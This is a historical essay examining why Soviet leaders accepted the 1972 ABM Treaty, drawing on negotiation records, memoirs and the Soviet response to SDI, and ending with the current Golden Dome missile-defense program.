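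*A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia* (Podvig, 2000) describes how Moscow's position on the treaty changed. After 1972, the Soviet Union was mostly answering American complaints about its compliance. In October 1991, Gorbachev agreed to discuss defenses that the treaty prohibited, and in early 1992 Boris Yeltsin proposed a joint global defense system. By 2000, Russian officials were calling the treaty the cornerstone of strategic stability and claiming that their position had never changed. Podvig also notes that their slogan about preserving the treaty "as signed in 1972" was odd, because the 1974 protocol had altered it substantially. If officials could forget their own policy of eight years earlier, their explanations of why the Soviet Union signed in 1972 need support from other evidence.

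Hindsight could also lead witnesses to understate how much they feared Safeguard in 1972. In 1991, Akhromeev told Hines that the Soviet Union could find cheap ways to counter SDI. Soviet officials had good reason to say so, since admitting serious alarm would have helped Reagan's case for SDI. A witness who remembers no fear of Safeguard may be projecting that later attitude onto 1972, just as one who remembers fear may be projecting later alarm about SDI.

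| Witness | Position around 1972 | When he gave his account | Evidence on fear of losing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kornienko | Diplomat | 1992 | Keldysh stopped a competition in missile defense, for reasons not given |
| Illarionov | Aide to Ustinov | 1993 | Soviet missiles lagged, but his account of the 1969 meeting leaves out missile defense |
| Kalashnikov | Missile tester | 1993 | Retaliation would be weak, but nobody could intercept warheads |
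| Danilevich | General Staff officer | 1990–94 | The Soviet Union could not survive a nuclear war |
| Timerbaev | Diplomat | After the Soviet period | Moscow was making progress in missile defense |

Kornienko's claim deserves the most weight because it concerns missile defense and names the people involved. Burr and Savranskaya also describe Keldysh as an opponent of major ABM investment, but they rely on Hines's study, so this is not a second, independent report. Timerbaev's account is the only one in the table that directly describes Soviet expectations for the technology, and it describes them as favorable.

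No published Politburo record appears to explain why the leadership accepted the treaty, and the principals died before Hines and colleagues began their interviews. Grechko died in 1976, Keldysh in 1978, Brezhnev in 1982 and Ustinov in 1984. Hines and colleagues argue that interviews can explain decisions better than documents can, which may be true when the people who made the decisions can be interviewed. Their Soviet witnesses were mostly officers, weapons specialists and staff officials, who talked mainly about offensive missiles and war plans.

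Politburo minutes might also reveal little about the motive, because Brezhnev's annoyance at Yalta implies that he expected his advisers to settle disagreements before a formal meeting. A staff paper written for Ustinov's commission before Moscow proposed an agreement on missile defense alone in 1970 would probably reveal more, especially if it estimated what an enlarged Safeguard could do to Soviet retaliation.

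## How did Moscow's position on missile defense change between 1964 and 1972?

In 1967 Moscow argued for missile defense, but in December 1970 it proposed an agreement to limit only missile defense. That change is consistent with a growing fear of American defenses, but such a fear explains less well how Soviet negotiators then bargained. They refused unequal limits for a year, resisted tight limits on large radars, where the United States was ahead, and tried to keep the treaty from covering future technologies.

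### Refusal, 1964 to 1967

In January 1964, William Foster suggested that both countries give up large missile defenses, but this led to no agreement. The Soviet Union was building the Moscow system and the United States had deployed nothing, so Soviet leaders had little reason to fear a race. By late 1966 the question was at least open. In a State Department conversation that Judd recorded in *Memorandum of Conversation*, one participant said that Moscow had made no decision "to go all out" on missile defense. Soviet civilian leaders probably still considered it experimental, but the military wanted it and was in a strong position.

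Premier Kosygin told the British much the same in February 1967. According to Weiss's notes, Kosygin said his government had made no final decision and that he did not want to develop such systems. He also remarked in passing that the United States was doing less work in the field than the Soviet Union. He was one of the few Soviet leaders to leave a direct statement about who was ahead, and he put the Soviet Union in front, at least in effort. But he was arguing against limits, which gave him a motive to sound confident. He also said he fully understood that one side's defenses push the other to build more offensive weapons, so he already knew the argument McNamara made to him four months later.

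Johnson and Kosygin met at Glassboro on 23 and 25 June 1967. According to the summary of their talks in *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State (Read)*, Kosygin told Johnson that offensive weapons, not missile defenses, had caused most of the world's tension. Over lunch, McNamara urged limits on both. Kosygin said he would agree if the Americans would consider the whole arms race, and McNamara answered that this was what he meant. Two days later, Kosygin complained again that the American proposals covered only defenses. Johnson corrected him, and Kosygin said he saw little chance of progress while the Vietnam War continued and the Middle East remained unsettled.

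Johnson told Kosygin that he was holding back full development of an American system so that the two governments could explore the question first. If Kosygin expected to lose the race, he should have wanted to prolong that delay, and starting talks was the easiest way to do it. But he would not name a time or place for them, and McNamara announced Sentinel less than three months later.

Kosygin was thinking about money. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* of the 25 June lunch, he said he had to go home to present a three-year budget and that agencies kept asking for more than he could give. Johnson suggested that a deal on missile defense would at least stop military budgets from growing. Kosygin did not pursue the suggestion, and said that talk of cuts was academic while the United States was spending more than $20 billion on Vietnam.

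The Soviet government may have been unable to agree on missile defense in 1967. In an August letter to Secretary of State Dean Rusk, an American diplomat in Moscow described a lunch with Ambassador Dobrynin (State Department, 1967). Dobrynin said that opponents of an agreement could raise technical arguments that no diplomat could dispute. The American took these opponents to be the Soviet military, and understood that the government had been debating the question for some time. Dobrynin also thought that the large audience at Glassboro had inhibited McNamara, who had been much more convincing when he and Dobrynin talked alone.

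### From talks to a limit of one site

Soviet leaders delayed for another year by tying arms talks to Vietnam and the Middle East, according to the State Department's history of the period. On 1 July 1968, the day they signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the US and Soviet governments announced that they would negotiate on offensive and defensive weapons. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in August kept the talks from starting. On 20 January 1969, the day Nixon took office, Moscow offered to revive the plan for talks, according to a chronology in Russian Life (2007).

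Moscow had dropped its condition about the war in Vietnam, which was still going on. Since Glassboro, the United States had announced Sentinel and flown its first MIRV tests, while the Soviet government had cut back the Moscow system. An American defense was now a real prospect, and a Soviet one looked less useful than before.

Moscow did not want to seem eager for talks, however. In May 1969, Dobrynin had dinner with Llewellyn Thompson, a former American ambassador to Moscow. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1969), he said that American press reports had disturbed the Soviet leadership by claiming that economic pressure was driving it to negotiate. More than a month earlier, Moscow had told him not to raise the subject of talks. His remark is poor evidence for or against the press claim, because the Soviet government had reason to object whether it was hiding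 economic trouble or annoyed by a false report.

By the time the talks opened in Helsinki in November 1969, the Soviet position on missile defense had changed. According to the American records summarized in *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* (Burr, 2001), the chief Soviet negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, worried that missile defenses were destabilizing, and the Soviet side showed concern about Safeguard. In January 1970, Kissinger told Nixon that Moscow most likely wanted a limited system that could stop an attack by a third country. Nixon wrote in the margin, "This is what they will insist on."

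In April 1970, the American delegation proposed limiting each side to defending its capital. Nixon and Kissinger may have expected Moscow to refuse, which would have helped them ask Congress for more Safeguard sites, but the Soviet delegation showed interest almost immediately and strongly reaffirmed its support in August. The proposal became so closely associated with Moscow that it appears as "the Soviet NCA ABM proposal" in minutes of a White House meeting released by the CIA. NCA stood for National Command Authority, meaning the capital.

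Quick acceptance is what we would expect if the Soviet Union feared losing the race, because a limit of one site each would have stopped almost all of the roughly twelve sites the United States was planning. But a confident Soviet government would also have liked the offer, because it could keep its Moscow system.

A complete ban would have been a better test, since Moscow would have had to dismantle its own system to eliminate the American one. The United States offered such a ban as an alternative in August 1970. American officials thought the Soviets were ambivalent about it, and Nixon later forbade his delegation to raise it, so Moscow never had to make a firm choice.

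Soviet diplomats also became less willing to let other disputes interfere with arms talks. In 1967, the Vietnam War had been Kosygin's reason for not starting them. In May 1970, after American forces had entered Cambodia, an adviser close to Brezhnev told an American official that Moscow would not break off the talks, although further bombing might force it to. A note to Smith's *Letter From the Chief of the Delegation to the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks* records the conversation.

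### What Moscow paid for an agreement

In December 1970, Moscow formally proposed an agreement on missile defense alone, leaving offensive weapons for later. At Glassboro, Kosygin had objected to exactly this kind of negotiation. Early in 1970, Kissinger had secretly told Dobrynin that the United States might consider a limited agreement, which probably encouraged the proposal. The proposed agreement would have stopped Safeguard without limiting Soviet production of offensive missiles, so Moscow had reason to like it whether or not it feared Safeguard.

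On 9 January 1971, Kissinger went to the Soviet embassy and offered a deal. The United States would accept an agreement on missile defense if the Soviet Union started no new ICBM launchers while the two sides negotiated limits on offensive weapons. According to the University of Virginia Press, Dobrynin confirmed in early February that the Politburo had agreed in principle, though it still preferred to limit only defenses. Moscow was now willing to restrict its own missiles in order to restrict American interceptors, the step that best fits fear of an American defense.

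Moscow gave up little, however. The Soviet Union already had more ICBMs than the United States, and the freeze allowed it to develop MIRVs. Dobrynin also kept submarine missiles out of the freeze at first. When the Americans later insisted on counting them, Kissinger agreed to a limit of 62 submarines and 950 launchers, which Burr describes as the fleet Moscow had wanted in the first place.

By the spring of 1971, some Soviet diplomats were in a hurry to reach an agreement. At a dinner on 4 May, Semenov, working from a written brief and new instructions, suggested linking a missile-defense agreement with restraint on ICBMs. Two members of his delegation, Nikolai Kishilov and probably Timerbaev (the transcript garbles his name), told an American colleague how important it was to reach a first agreement that year. The State Department's *Editorial Note* reproduces the telephone conversation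 in which Kissinger read these reports to Dobrynin. Kissinger was furious because he wanted the White House to make the deal privately through Dobrynin.

Dobrynin had expected the agreement to limit each country to one site, at its capital. Kissinger refused, and Moscow gave way. On 20 May, Nixon announced that the two governments would negotiate a missile-defense agreement and an offensive freeze together. Moscow had let the Americans reopen a question it had considered more or less settled a year earlier, which suggests that it wanted a treaty quite badly.

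### Four sites to one

The Americans had already begun asking for more sites than the Soviet Union would have. Congress was paying for Safeguard sites at missile fields, so Nixon wanted a proposal that would preserve those sites. On 26 March 1971, the American delegation proposed that the United States defend four missile fields while the Soviet Union defended Moscow. The two sides changed their offers several times over the next thirteen months.

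| Date | American offer | Soviet position |
|---|---|---|
| April 1970 | One site each, at the capital | Accepted |
| March 1971 | Four missile fields for the United States, Moscow for the Soviet Union | One capital site each |
| July 1971 | Each side chooses its capital or three missile fields | One capital site each |
| September 1971 | Each side chooses its capital or two missile fields | One capital and one missile field each |
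| Early April 1972 | Two sites each: a missile field, plus either the capital or a second field | Both capitals, one American missile field and two Soviet ones |
| 22 April 1972 | Kissinger accepts Brezhnev's proposal | One capital and one missile field each |

The American offer of a choice between defending a capital and defending several missile fields was less equal than it sounded, because the Soviet Union had already built its system around Moscow and would have had to abandon it to get the larger number of sites.

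Petr Pleshakov, a deputy minister in the ministry that built Soviet radars, led the questioning when the Americans presented the four-to-one offer. Burr describes his questions as sharp but good-natured. The Soviets thought the offer absurd and asked why the Americans would not keep to the limit under which each side would defend only its capital. Nixon knew that his delegation considered the proposal unacceptable to Moscow, but he hoped it would make the Soviets worry that Safeguard would grow into a defense of the whole United States.

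That tactic depended on Soviet leaders being afraid, and it produced no concession on the ratio. A government that expected to lose a race to twelve sites might have settled for a treaty that allowed four, but Moscow held out for equal numbers and got them. In April 1972 it also asked for slightly more than equality, arguing that Soviet missile fields held fewer launchers each than American ones. It offered to delay building the second Soviet field for three to five years if the Americans delayed defending Washington.

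Soviet negotiators had good reason to think they could wait. Two members of Kissinger's staff wrote in January 1971 that Congress was highly unlikely to fund a nationwide defense and might end Safeguard altogether. They estimated that four sites would save only about ten Minuteman missiles in the worst case they considered for 1979. Soviet officials could not see the memorandum, but they could follow the congressional debate in American newspapers.

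Tigay's thesis, *Pravda Told the Truth* (2012), compares American and Soviet records of the negotiations with articles in *Pravda* and *Izvestiia*, the main Soviet newspapers. Soviet diplomats often brought up American opposition to missile defense, and both they and the newspapers quoted the American press on it. The diplomats also talked about a Leninist foreign policy of peace, even in private, but above all they stressed that a treaty had to be equal. When Brezhnev and Nixon signed the treaty, the newspapers praised it for its equality. Tigay takes the match between private and public language as a sign that officials controlled the newspapers and that ideology shaped Soviet policy.

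The match between private and published statements does not prove that Soviet diplomats believed what they said, because diplomats following a script would also have used the same words in both. A Soviet diplomat would not have told the Americans that his country expected to lose. The emphasis on equality is still some evidence of that expectation, because equal limits are worth most to the side that would otherwise have fallen behind. But a proud government would also have had good reason to demand equality, so the wording alone does not establish Moscow's motive.

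The final compromise grew out of a conversation in April 1972, as the two delegations returned from a ski trip to Lapland. Raymond Garthoff, the American delegation's executive secretary, discussed missile-defense sites with Kishilov and Oleg Grinevsky of the Soviet Foreign Ministry. He said that, in his personal view, each side might have one site at its capital and one at a missile field. Moscow treated this as an official American initiative. When Kissinger secretly visited Moscow a few days later, Brezhnev read him the proposal from a note, with 100 interceptors at each site, and Kissinger accepted.

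### A ban on national defense, but not on large radars

Aleksandr Shchukin, a member of the Soviet delegation, proposed the treaty's central promise, not to build a nationwide missile defense, on 30 November 1971. If Soviet leaders were afraid that Safeguard would expand, this was the clause they needed most. Gerard Smith, who led the American delegation, took the proposal as evidence that Moscow accepted the theory of mutual deterrence. His delegation also suspected that the Soviets were offering a broad promise as a way to avoid the specific limits on radars and future systems that the Americans wanted.

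The radar talks partly support that suspicion. The Americans pushed for strict limits on large radars, and the Soviet side resisted. A government worried about a sudden American expansion should have wanted those limits, because large radars were the slowest part of a defense to build and the United States was ahead in them.

The sharpest dispute concerned large radars that were not part of a missile defense. The Americans wanted to cap their "potential" at three million, the level of the smallest missile-guidance radar in Safeguard, and the agreed statements eventually set that limit. Soviet negotiators seemed to accept it in late April 1972, then tried in May to raise it to 50 million, but yielded just before the summit. Burr suggests that the Soviet military may have been behind the attempt. Officers who wanted big new radars for early warning or for tracking satellites could have had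 reason to object to the lower cap even if they were also worried about Safeguard.

Soviet negotiators accepted other limits much more easily. By September 1971 they had largely agreed to the bans on mobile systems and rapid-fire launchers that became part of Article V. The mobile ban ruled out deploying the Soviet S-225, so Moscow was willing to give up some of its own options.

### "Other physical principles"

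Agreed Statement D required the two governments to discuss and agree on specific limits if either created a new kind of missile defense, such as one that used lasers. Alexei Arbatov, a Russian arms-control specialist, writes for the Russian International Affairs Council that Moscow insisted on the statement. He connects it with a Soviet laser that he says engineers were already testing at Sary Shagan.

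By contrast, the American records that Burr summarizes indicate that Washington wanted the statement and Soviet negotiators resisted it. In August 1971, Nixon told his delegation to seek a ban on deploying any missile defense that used new kinds of components. Shchukin opposed it in November, arguing that no serious treaty had ever prohibited "something unknown". In December he asked why the two sides should forbid components that did the same job more efficiently and cheaply. Grinevsky offered to accept the American definition of a missile-defense system if the Americans dropped their clause on future systems.

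Garthoff then suggested moving the subject from the treaty to a separate agreed text, and gave Grinevsky a draft on 21 December. In January, Grinevsky and Kishilov were ready to agree that the treaty would cover new devices such as laser interceptors, but other members of their delegation, presumably officers, still objected. By 26 January 1972 the Soviet side had accepted the American position on everything except where the provision should appear. On 1 February, Grinevsky telephoned Garthoff to say that his delegation would probably approve the text if it included the words "based on other physical principles".

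So the Americans proposed the restriction, and the Soviets added the phrase. Arbatov may have been thinking of Moscow's insistence on a separate statement instead of a treaty article, or he may have been wrong about the origin. His explanation of the motive is more plausible than his account of the negotiation, because Soviet resistance fits a wish to protect the laser. The added phrase probably helped Moscow too, since without it the statement might have covered ordinary improvements to radars and interceptors.

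The Americans were protecting the same kind of research. Nixon's instructions left both sides free to develop lasers at fixed land sites, and he forbade his delegation to discuss future systems in detail, to avoid drawing attention to American interest in them.

For several months, then, the Soviet delegation opposed a ban on any missile-defense technology the Americans might invent next. Soviet leaders may have thought they could succeed with lasers, or one well-connected laboratory may have persuaded the military to defend its program. Either way, pessimism about technology did not shape the whole Soviet position.

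### The right to leave

Soviet negotiators do not seem to have fought the clause that let either side leave the treaty on six months' notice, though a government that wanted to tie down a stronger rival should have disliked it. By 24 September 1971, eight months before the signing, the two delegations had a joint draft that included the clause in much the same words as the final treaty. Burr lists it among the points on which they had reached or were close to agreement, and mentions no Soviet objection.

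Moscow did try to make the agreement more binding in another way, by seeking a treaty rather than a lesser kind of agreement. The Americans accepted this in January 1972. Smith explained that a treaty would become part of the supreme law of the United States and that a Senate vote would build broad political support for it. That made it politically harder for an American president to withdraw, though he kept the right to do so.

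Kissinger's staff did not think the treaty bound the United States tightly. In the *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), prepared for the summit, they wrote that the United States could "break out" by invoking its national interest if Soviet missiles came to threaten American retaliation. "Nothing is lost," they added. On 9 May, Smith had warned that the United States might withdraw if progress on offensive weapons was slow, but Brezhnev still signed.

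Moscow's attitude to withdrawing from the treaty changed in the 1980s, when it faced a new American program. Nazarkin recalls that Soviet negotiators demanded a promise not to leave the treaty for 15 to 20 years, then reduced the demand to ten. He thought it awkward to write one treaty about not withdrawing from another. He did not know who proposed the promise but guessed that it came from military and industrial officials who believed ten years would be enough to find reliable ways to get through an American missile defense.

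The treaty's six-month notice period for withdrawal may have seemed long enough in 1972, because a country that withdrew could not have built a defense in that time. Even the North Dakota site, already under construction when Brezhnev signed, took three more years to finish. Because the treaty also limited radars, the United States would have had to build most of a nationwide system from scratch while Soviet factories kept building missiles.

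## Did the American program of the 1980s revive the same fear?

The American program revived the fear to some degree. In October 1986, days before he met Reagan in Reykjavik, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev warned the Politburo that the country could be "drawn into an arms race that is beyond our strength" and would lose it. No known document from 1972 states the fear so plainly. But Soviet planners soon turned to cheaper ways of defeating an American defense, and in December 1987 Gorbachev signed a major missile treaty that did not limit American missile defenses.

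Reagan's speech of March 1983 led to the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research program on missile defenses in several layers, some of them in space. SDI is a useful second test of the fear-of-losing explanation because the Soviet records on it are much better. Vitalii Kataev, the Central Committee official who complained about skewed intelligence, kept copies of official papers and his own notes. Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* uses them to reconstruct how Moscow responded.

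### Who was alarmed

Soviet leaders immediately accused the United States of trying to prevent Soviet retaliation after an American first strike, the same danger that a thin defense had posed around 1970. American intelligence analysts reasoned the same way about Soviet defenses in 1983, judging that Moscow would have little confidence in stopping a full attack but would value its defenses against American retaliation weakened by a Soviet first strike.

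Despite the protests, Soviet policy changed little for two years. Kataev's notes on the Military-Industrial Commission, which supervised arms production, cover about 20 meetings in the third quarter of 1983, and none dealt with SDI. When Moscow agreed in November 1984 to resume arms talks, its positions on missiles were much the same as in 1983. Podvig argues that a government whose main goal was to stop SDI would have offered something in exchange.

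Soviet scientists doubted that the new weapons would work soon. A commission under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov concluded that even prototypes of weapons based on lasers and other energy beams were unlikely before about 2000. Soviet engineers had already tried to shoot down warheads with lasers in a program called Terra-3, which the government ended in 1978 because the lasers did not perform well enough. Soviet negotiators were probably protecting this work in 1972 when they resisted limits on future technologies.

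The Soviet defense industry welcomed SDI because it provided an argument for projects the industry already wanted. In *It's Laboratory or Goodbye*, Gerold Yonas, SDI's first chief scientist, quotes a Soviet specialist on the United States who remembered colleagues greeting SDI "with open arms" and expecting "to be showered with funds." Yonas thought the program had achieved too little by 1986 to frighten anyone.

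### Copying the American program

On 15 July 1985, the Soviet leadership approved two large research programs. D-20 covered ground-based defenses, including successors to the Moscow system and short-range interceptors for missile silos. SK-1000 covered space-based defenses and anti-satellite weapons. The aim was to have the technology ready by 1995 in case the country needed a multilayered defense. The decision did not commit the government to deploying anything.

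The scale of these programs is a poor measure of Soviet alarm. Most of the projects already existed, and SK-1000 covered nearly every Soviet rocket and satellite program of the time, including the Mir space station. Podvig thinks the ministries bundled the projects together to make their funding more secure. Few of the new projects got beyond paper research, so he doubts that the response to SDI added much to the economic burden.

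The Soviet government also had sobering estimates of its existing defenses. The 1985 memo from Kataev's papers, which the Russian Nuclear Forces Project translated, gives figures for the upgraded Moscow system and its planned successors.

| System | Status in 1985 | ICBMs it was meant to stop | Pershing II missiles it was meant to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-35M, the upgraded Moscow system | On duty since 1979 | One, from some directions | Up to 6 |
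| A-135 | Due in 1987 | One or two modern ones | Up to 35 |
| A-235 | Due for tests in 1995 | 8 to 12 "complex ballistic targets" | Up to 40 |

A complex ballistic target probably meant one warhead with its decoys. Podvig thinks the figures for the A-135 also count warheads rather than missiles. If so, a single American MX missile, which carried ten warheads, would have overwhelmed the A-135 even if the system worked as designed. (Another paper in the archive gives the A-235 a capacity of 80 Pershings instead of 40, so the planners' numbers were not firm.) In 1987, the Defense Ministry tested a prototype of the A-135 and sent it back to industry for more work.

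These estimates do not settle whether Soviet officials feared losing a race. A leader who believed that American engineers were better could take them as proof that his own side was hopelessly behind, but others could take them as proof of their belief that missile defense did not work for anyone. Soviet officials expressed both views in the 1980s, sometimes within weeks of each other.

### The turn to countermeasures

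On 14 October 1986, two days after the Reykjavik summit, the Politburo asked the military and the defense industry for ways to defeat an American defense, especially its satellites. The Defense Council received two programs in July 1987, and the leadership approved them soon afterward. Some of the projects dated from 1984 or earlier, but Moscow took more than four years after Reagan's speech to adopt a coordinated plan, and it first tried to imitate the American program.

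One program, Protivodeystviye ("counteraction"), aimed to get missiles through a space-based defense. Such a defense works best when it hits a missile in its boost phase, before the warheads and decoys separate. The planned countermeasures included several ways to make that harder.

- New engines would burn for a shorter time and give the satellites less time to fire.
- Missiles would rotate, so that a laser could not keep heating the same spot.
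- A heavy missile would have eight small second stages instead of one, which would turn one target into eight early in the flight.
- Gliding warheads would spend most of their flight in the atmosphere, where defenses built to intercept objects in space could not easily reach them.

Planners also wanted to harden the silos of the largest missiles to withstand 300 atmospheres (about 4,500 pounds per square inch), fifteen times the strength assumed in the silo calculation of the MIRV period.

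The other program, Kontseptsiya-R, would have attacked the satellites with interceptors launched from the ground or from aircraft. Soviet officials estimated that it would cost about 5 percent as much as D-20 and less than 1 percent as much as SK-1000. The comparison with SK-1000 exaggerates how much cheaper it was to defeat SDI than to copy it, because SK-1000 contained most of the Soviet space effort. Podvig also warns that Soviet cost data are unreliable. Still, even D-20, which included no space stations, was estimated to cost about twenty times as much as Kontseptsiya-R.

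None of the planned missile countermeasures entered service in the Soviet period. They were meant for use if arms talks failed or the United States left the ABM Treaty. Engineers could fit them into the next generation of missiles, due in the mid-1990s. One ground-based anti-satellite system entered service in April 1991. Another, which would have used existing missile silos, made a test flight in November 1990, and officials had discussed building as many as a hundred interceptors for it.

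Meanwhile, the effort to copy SDI lost its political support. Its showpiece was Skif-DM, a test version of a laser satellite that the industry had rushed to finish. In February 1987, officials removed the experiments that looked like weapons tests, because Gorbachev was asking the United States not to conduct any. The Politburo approved the launch only at the last moment. On 15 May 1987 the rocket worked, but a software error kept the satellite from reaching orbit. By September the industry had stopped building the next satellite.

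Podvig concludes that SDI obstructed arms control instead of forcing it on Moscow. The Soviet side wanted to reduce offensive missiles and saw American defenses as an obstacle. SDI also strengthened those in Moscow who wanted a larger military program, and the leadership was not confident it could control them. In Podvig's account, the talks themselves gave Gorbachev the alternative he needed to turn down the defense industry.

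### The concessions at Reykjavik

The case against Podvig starts with Gorbachev's offer at the Reykjavik summit in October 1986. He proposed cutting strategic weapons by half and eliminating American and Soviet medium-range missiles in Europe. In return, he wanted both sides to stay in the ABM Treaty for ten years and confine tests of space-based defenses to the laboratory. By the last afternoon, he and Reagan were discussing the abolition of all nuclear weapons. Reagan would not accept the laboratory limit, and Gorbachev withdrew the whole package. The State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 260* reproduces an order in which Reagan called the "killing" of SDI the focus of the Soviet package.

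Yonas quotes the Cold War historian John Lewis Gaddis, who thought SDI might have pushed Soviet leaders "over the edge" into reform. Podvig (2013), in an earlier version of his study, concedes that Moscow's behavior was consistent with worry about its rival's technological superiority.

The Soviet preparations for the summit are better evidence than the bargaining. Holloway's *The Soviet Preparation for Reykjavik* publishes four of the preparatory papers and quotes Gorbachev's warning to the Politburo, "We will lose." His reason was that the existing race was already at the limit of what the country could do. One background paper put the Soviet Union four to five years behind in research on space-based defenses because of poorer sensors, optics and small computers, too little testing equipment, and a late start. This comes close to the fear of losing a missile-defense race that is said to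 have led the Soviet Union to sign the 1972 treaty.

The officials also valued the ABM Treaty as a way to slow down the United States, which was ahead. They wrote in the paper that keeping the treaty in force for at least ten years would delay the American system and give the Soviet Union time to do similar work and develop countermeasures. According to another paper, the Soviet Union could reduce its lag if the United States did not test space weapons for ten years.

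But the same papers did not describe a general Soviet inferiority. They rated the two countries about level in ground-based defenses and forecast that no one would deploy a full space-based defense until after 2010. They estimated that an American system might stop 99 percent of warheads, but only in theory and only around 2010 to 2020. Against 7,500 warheads, the limit under discussion, such a system would let 75 through, but far fewer if an American first strike had already destroyed most of the Soviet force. They also warned that, for lack of reliable information, their picture of some weapons might be "somewhat exaggerated."

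Gorbachev's changes to the Soviet position also fit Podvig's account. The draft by Marshal Akhromeev, Georgy Kornienko and a colleague put nuclear testing and space weapons first. Gorbachev rejected it and followed the advice of his aide Anatoly Chernyaev, who wanted to begin with cuts in strategic missiles. If stopping SDI had been Gorbachev's main purpose, he would have had little reason to move it down the list. At the summit, however, he refused to make the cuts without the laboratory limit, so he did not consider SDI a minor problem.

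Gorbachev told colleagues different things on different occasions. Before the Reykjavik summit, he was asking the Politburo to approve large concessions, which gave him a reason to stress the danger of a race. Afterward, he had to defend coming home without an agreement. Politburo notes of 14 October 1986 record the view that Washington was mistaken to think it could exhaust the Soviet Union economically or gain superiority through SDI. In public, according to the Los Angeles Times (1986), he said the main danger of SDI was political, because it would create mistrust, though he also warned that it could produce new weapons.

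Soviet decisions in the months after Reykjavik are a better test of this fear than anything Gorbachev said. According to *The Reykjavik File* (Savranskaya and Blanton, 2006), the Politburo was ready by 30 October 1986 to allow tests of missile defenses in the air and at ground test sites, but not in space. On 26 February 1987 it discussed whether to negotiate on the missiles in Europe separately from SDI. Notes of the meeting, in the National Security Archive's *On Soviet-American Relations and Negotiations on Nuclear and Space Armaments*, show that Gorbachev at first objected that "we need SS-20s to delay the deployment of SDI," referring to the main Soviet medium-range missile. By the end of the meeting he had decided to "untie the package" because he wanted to repair the damage to Soviet public standing after Moscow resumed nuclear tests.

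SDI had not become less threatening in the meantime. That same month, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger urged Reagan to deploy a first phase as soon as possible, according to the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting*. Gorbachev may not have known about that meeting, but he was already complaining about Washington's looser interpretation of the ABM Treaty. He gave up his leverage anyway, and the treaty of December 1987 eliminated both sides' medium-range missiles.

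A defender of the fear explanation could answer that Gorbachev was afraid in October but no longer afraid by February, because his experts had shown him how to beat an American defense. Podvig also gives the countermeasures much of the credit for Soviet confidence. The finished programs reached the Defense Council only in July 1987, too late to explain the change. But planners had analyzed an American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty in a January 1987 memo, and Savranskaya and Blanton write that Gorbachev's scientists had told him even before Reykjavik that decoys and extra warheads could defeat a defense cheaply. He apparently still worried after hearing this, at least until the talks collapsed.

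Yonas offers a different explanation for Gorbachev's insistence on laboratories. He surmises that Gorbachev feared his own arms industry most and wanted a rule that would keep Soviet space weapons on the ground too. The cuts to Skif-DM are consistent with that. But Yonas also reports that George Shultz, Reagan's secretary of state, told him in 2014 that Gorbachev believed the United States had already developed an effective technology.

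### What SDI can say about 1972

The Reykjavik background paper briefly explains the original treaty from the Soviet side. It says that when the first arms talks began, the United States was building Safeguard, and "even then it became apparent" that a defense on one side forces the other to look for ways to overcome it. The paper does not mention Soviet backwardness in 1972, although it freely discusses Soviet backwardness in 1986. This official recollection was written 14 years later by people arguing for the same treaty, and it deserves no more trust than the diplomats' memoirs. But it does show that officials willing to admit a lag did not think the treaty resulted from one.

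Safeguard was already under construction, while SDI was a research program for weapons that nobody had built. So Soviet leaders could wait and see in 1985, which Brezhnev perhaps could not do in 1970.

The Soviet missile force had also changed. When Brezhnev signed the treaty, the Soviet Union had not yet tested MIRVs, and its experts were unsure how many missiles it could launch after an American attack. By 1986 it had thousands of accurate warheads and could plan to add more. Soviet leaders might therefore have feared American defenses in 1972 even though they calmed down about them in 1987.

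It is also hard to infer Brezhnev's fears from Gorbachev's. Gorbachev was trying to reform an economy in much worse condition, and he personally wanted to abolish nuclear weapons. He also had an easier request to make, because he was asking Reagan to observe a treaty that the United States had already ratified, whereas Brezhnev had to accept a freeze on new ICBM launchers to obtain it.

The 1980s episode is most useful as evidence of how the Soviet government responded to pressure from an American program. Industry proposed to copy the program, scientists doubted that it would work, and political leaders eventually preferred cheaper countermeasures and an agreement. This resembles Kornienko's account of Keldysh's influence on Brezhnev. But the documents show that in the 1980s the government, and sometimes the same leader, both doubted the technology and feared American superiority.

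### Russia and China after the treaty

The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 and began to deploy a limited defense against long-range missiles. Russia answered mainly with weapons that could get around it. Lamb and Grego (2026), in *The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous*, point out that President Vladimir Putin presented new delivery systems in 2018 as a direct response to the withdrawal. They argue that the withdrawal gave both Russia and China a strong incentive to speed up work on such weapons.

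The gliding warhead that Russia's military tested in 2004, and presented as an answer to American missile defense, came from Albatros, a project that the Soviet government approved in February 1987. Podvig notes that the design bureau behind it was the only one without a new ICBM to develop and used the project to get one. The American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty probably gave an old program a new justification and more money. Russia also kept and modernized the system that protects the Moscow region, so it did not abandon missile defense altogether.

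In January 2025, President Donald Trump ordered a far more ambitious defense, now called Golden Dome, against missiles from Russia and China as well as smaller states. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026) describes its most disputed part, a network of satellites that would ram missiles while their engines are still burning. Article V of the ABM Treaty would have prohibited such a network.

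The plan has since narrowed, at least for the near term. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that General Michael Guetlein, who runs the program, said in September 2026 that it was giving priority to two smaller threats, an attack by a "rogue nation" and a surprise strike on the country's leaders. He expects to finish that stage by 2028 and a more advanced one by 2035. He puts the cost at $185 billion over ten years, while the Congressional Budget Office estimated $1.2 trillion over twenty years for a system that would do everything in Trump's order. Twelve contractors have passed ground tests for the space-based interceptors, and flight tests are due to begin in 2027.

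The Senate majority leader indicated in September that the next $18 billion for Golden Dome was unlikely to pass. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Faces Budget Uncertainty Amid Growth* reports that the program's head had warned it would probably end without additional funding.

Russia and China have so far relied on offense. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, New START, expired in February 2026, so Russia is free to put more warheads on its existing missiles. Lamb and Grego expect it to do so if it doubts that its missiles will get through. China is reportedly enlarging its nuclear arsenal, though it may have reasons unrelated to American defenses. Brookings' *The right dome for America* (2026) warns that Golden Dome could cause an arms race without providing the promised protection.

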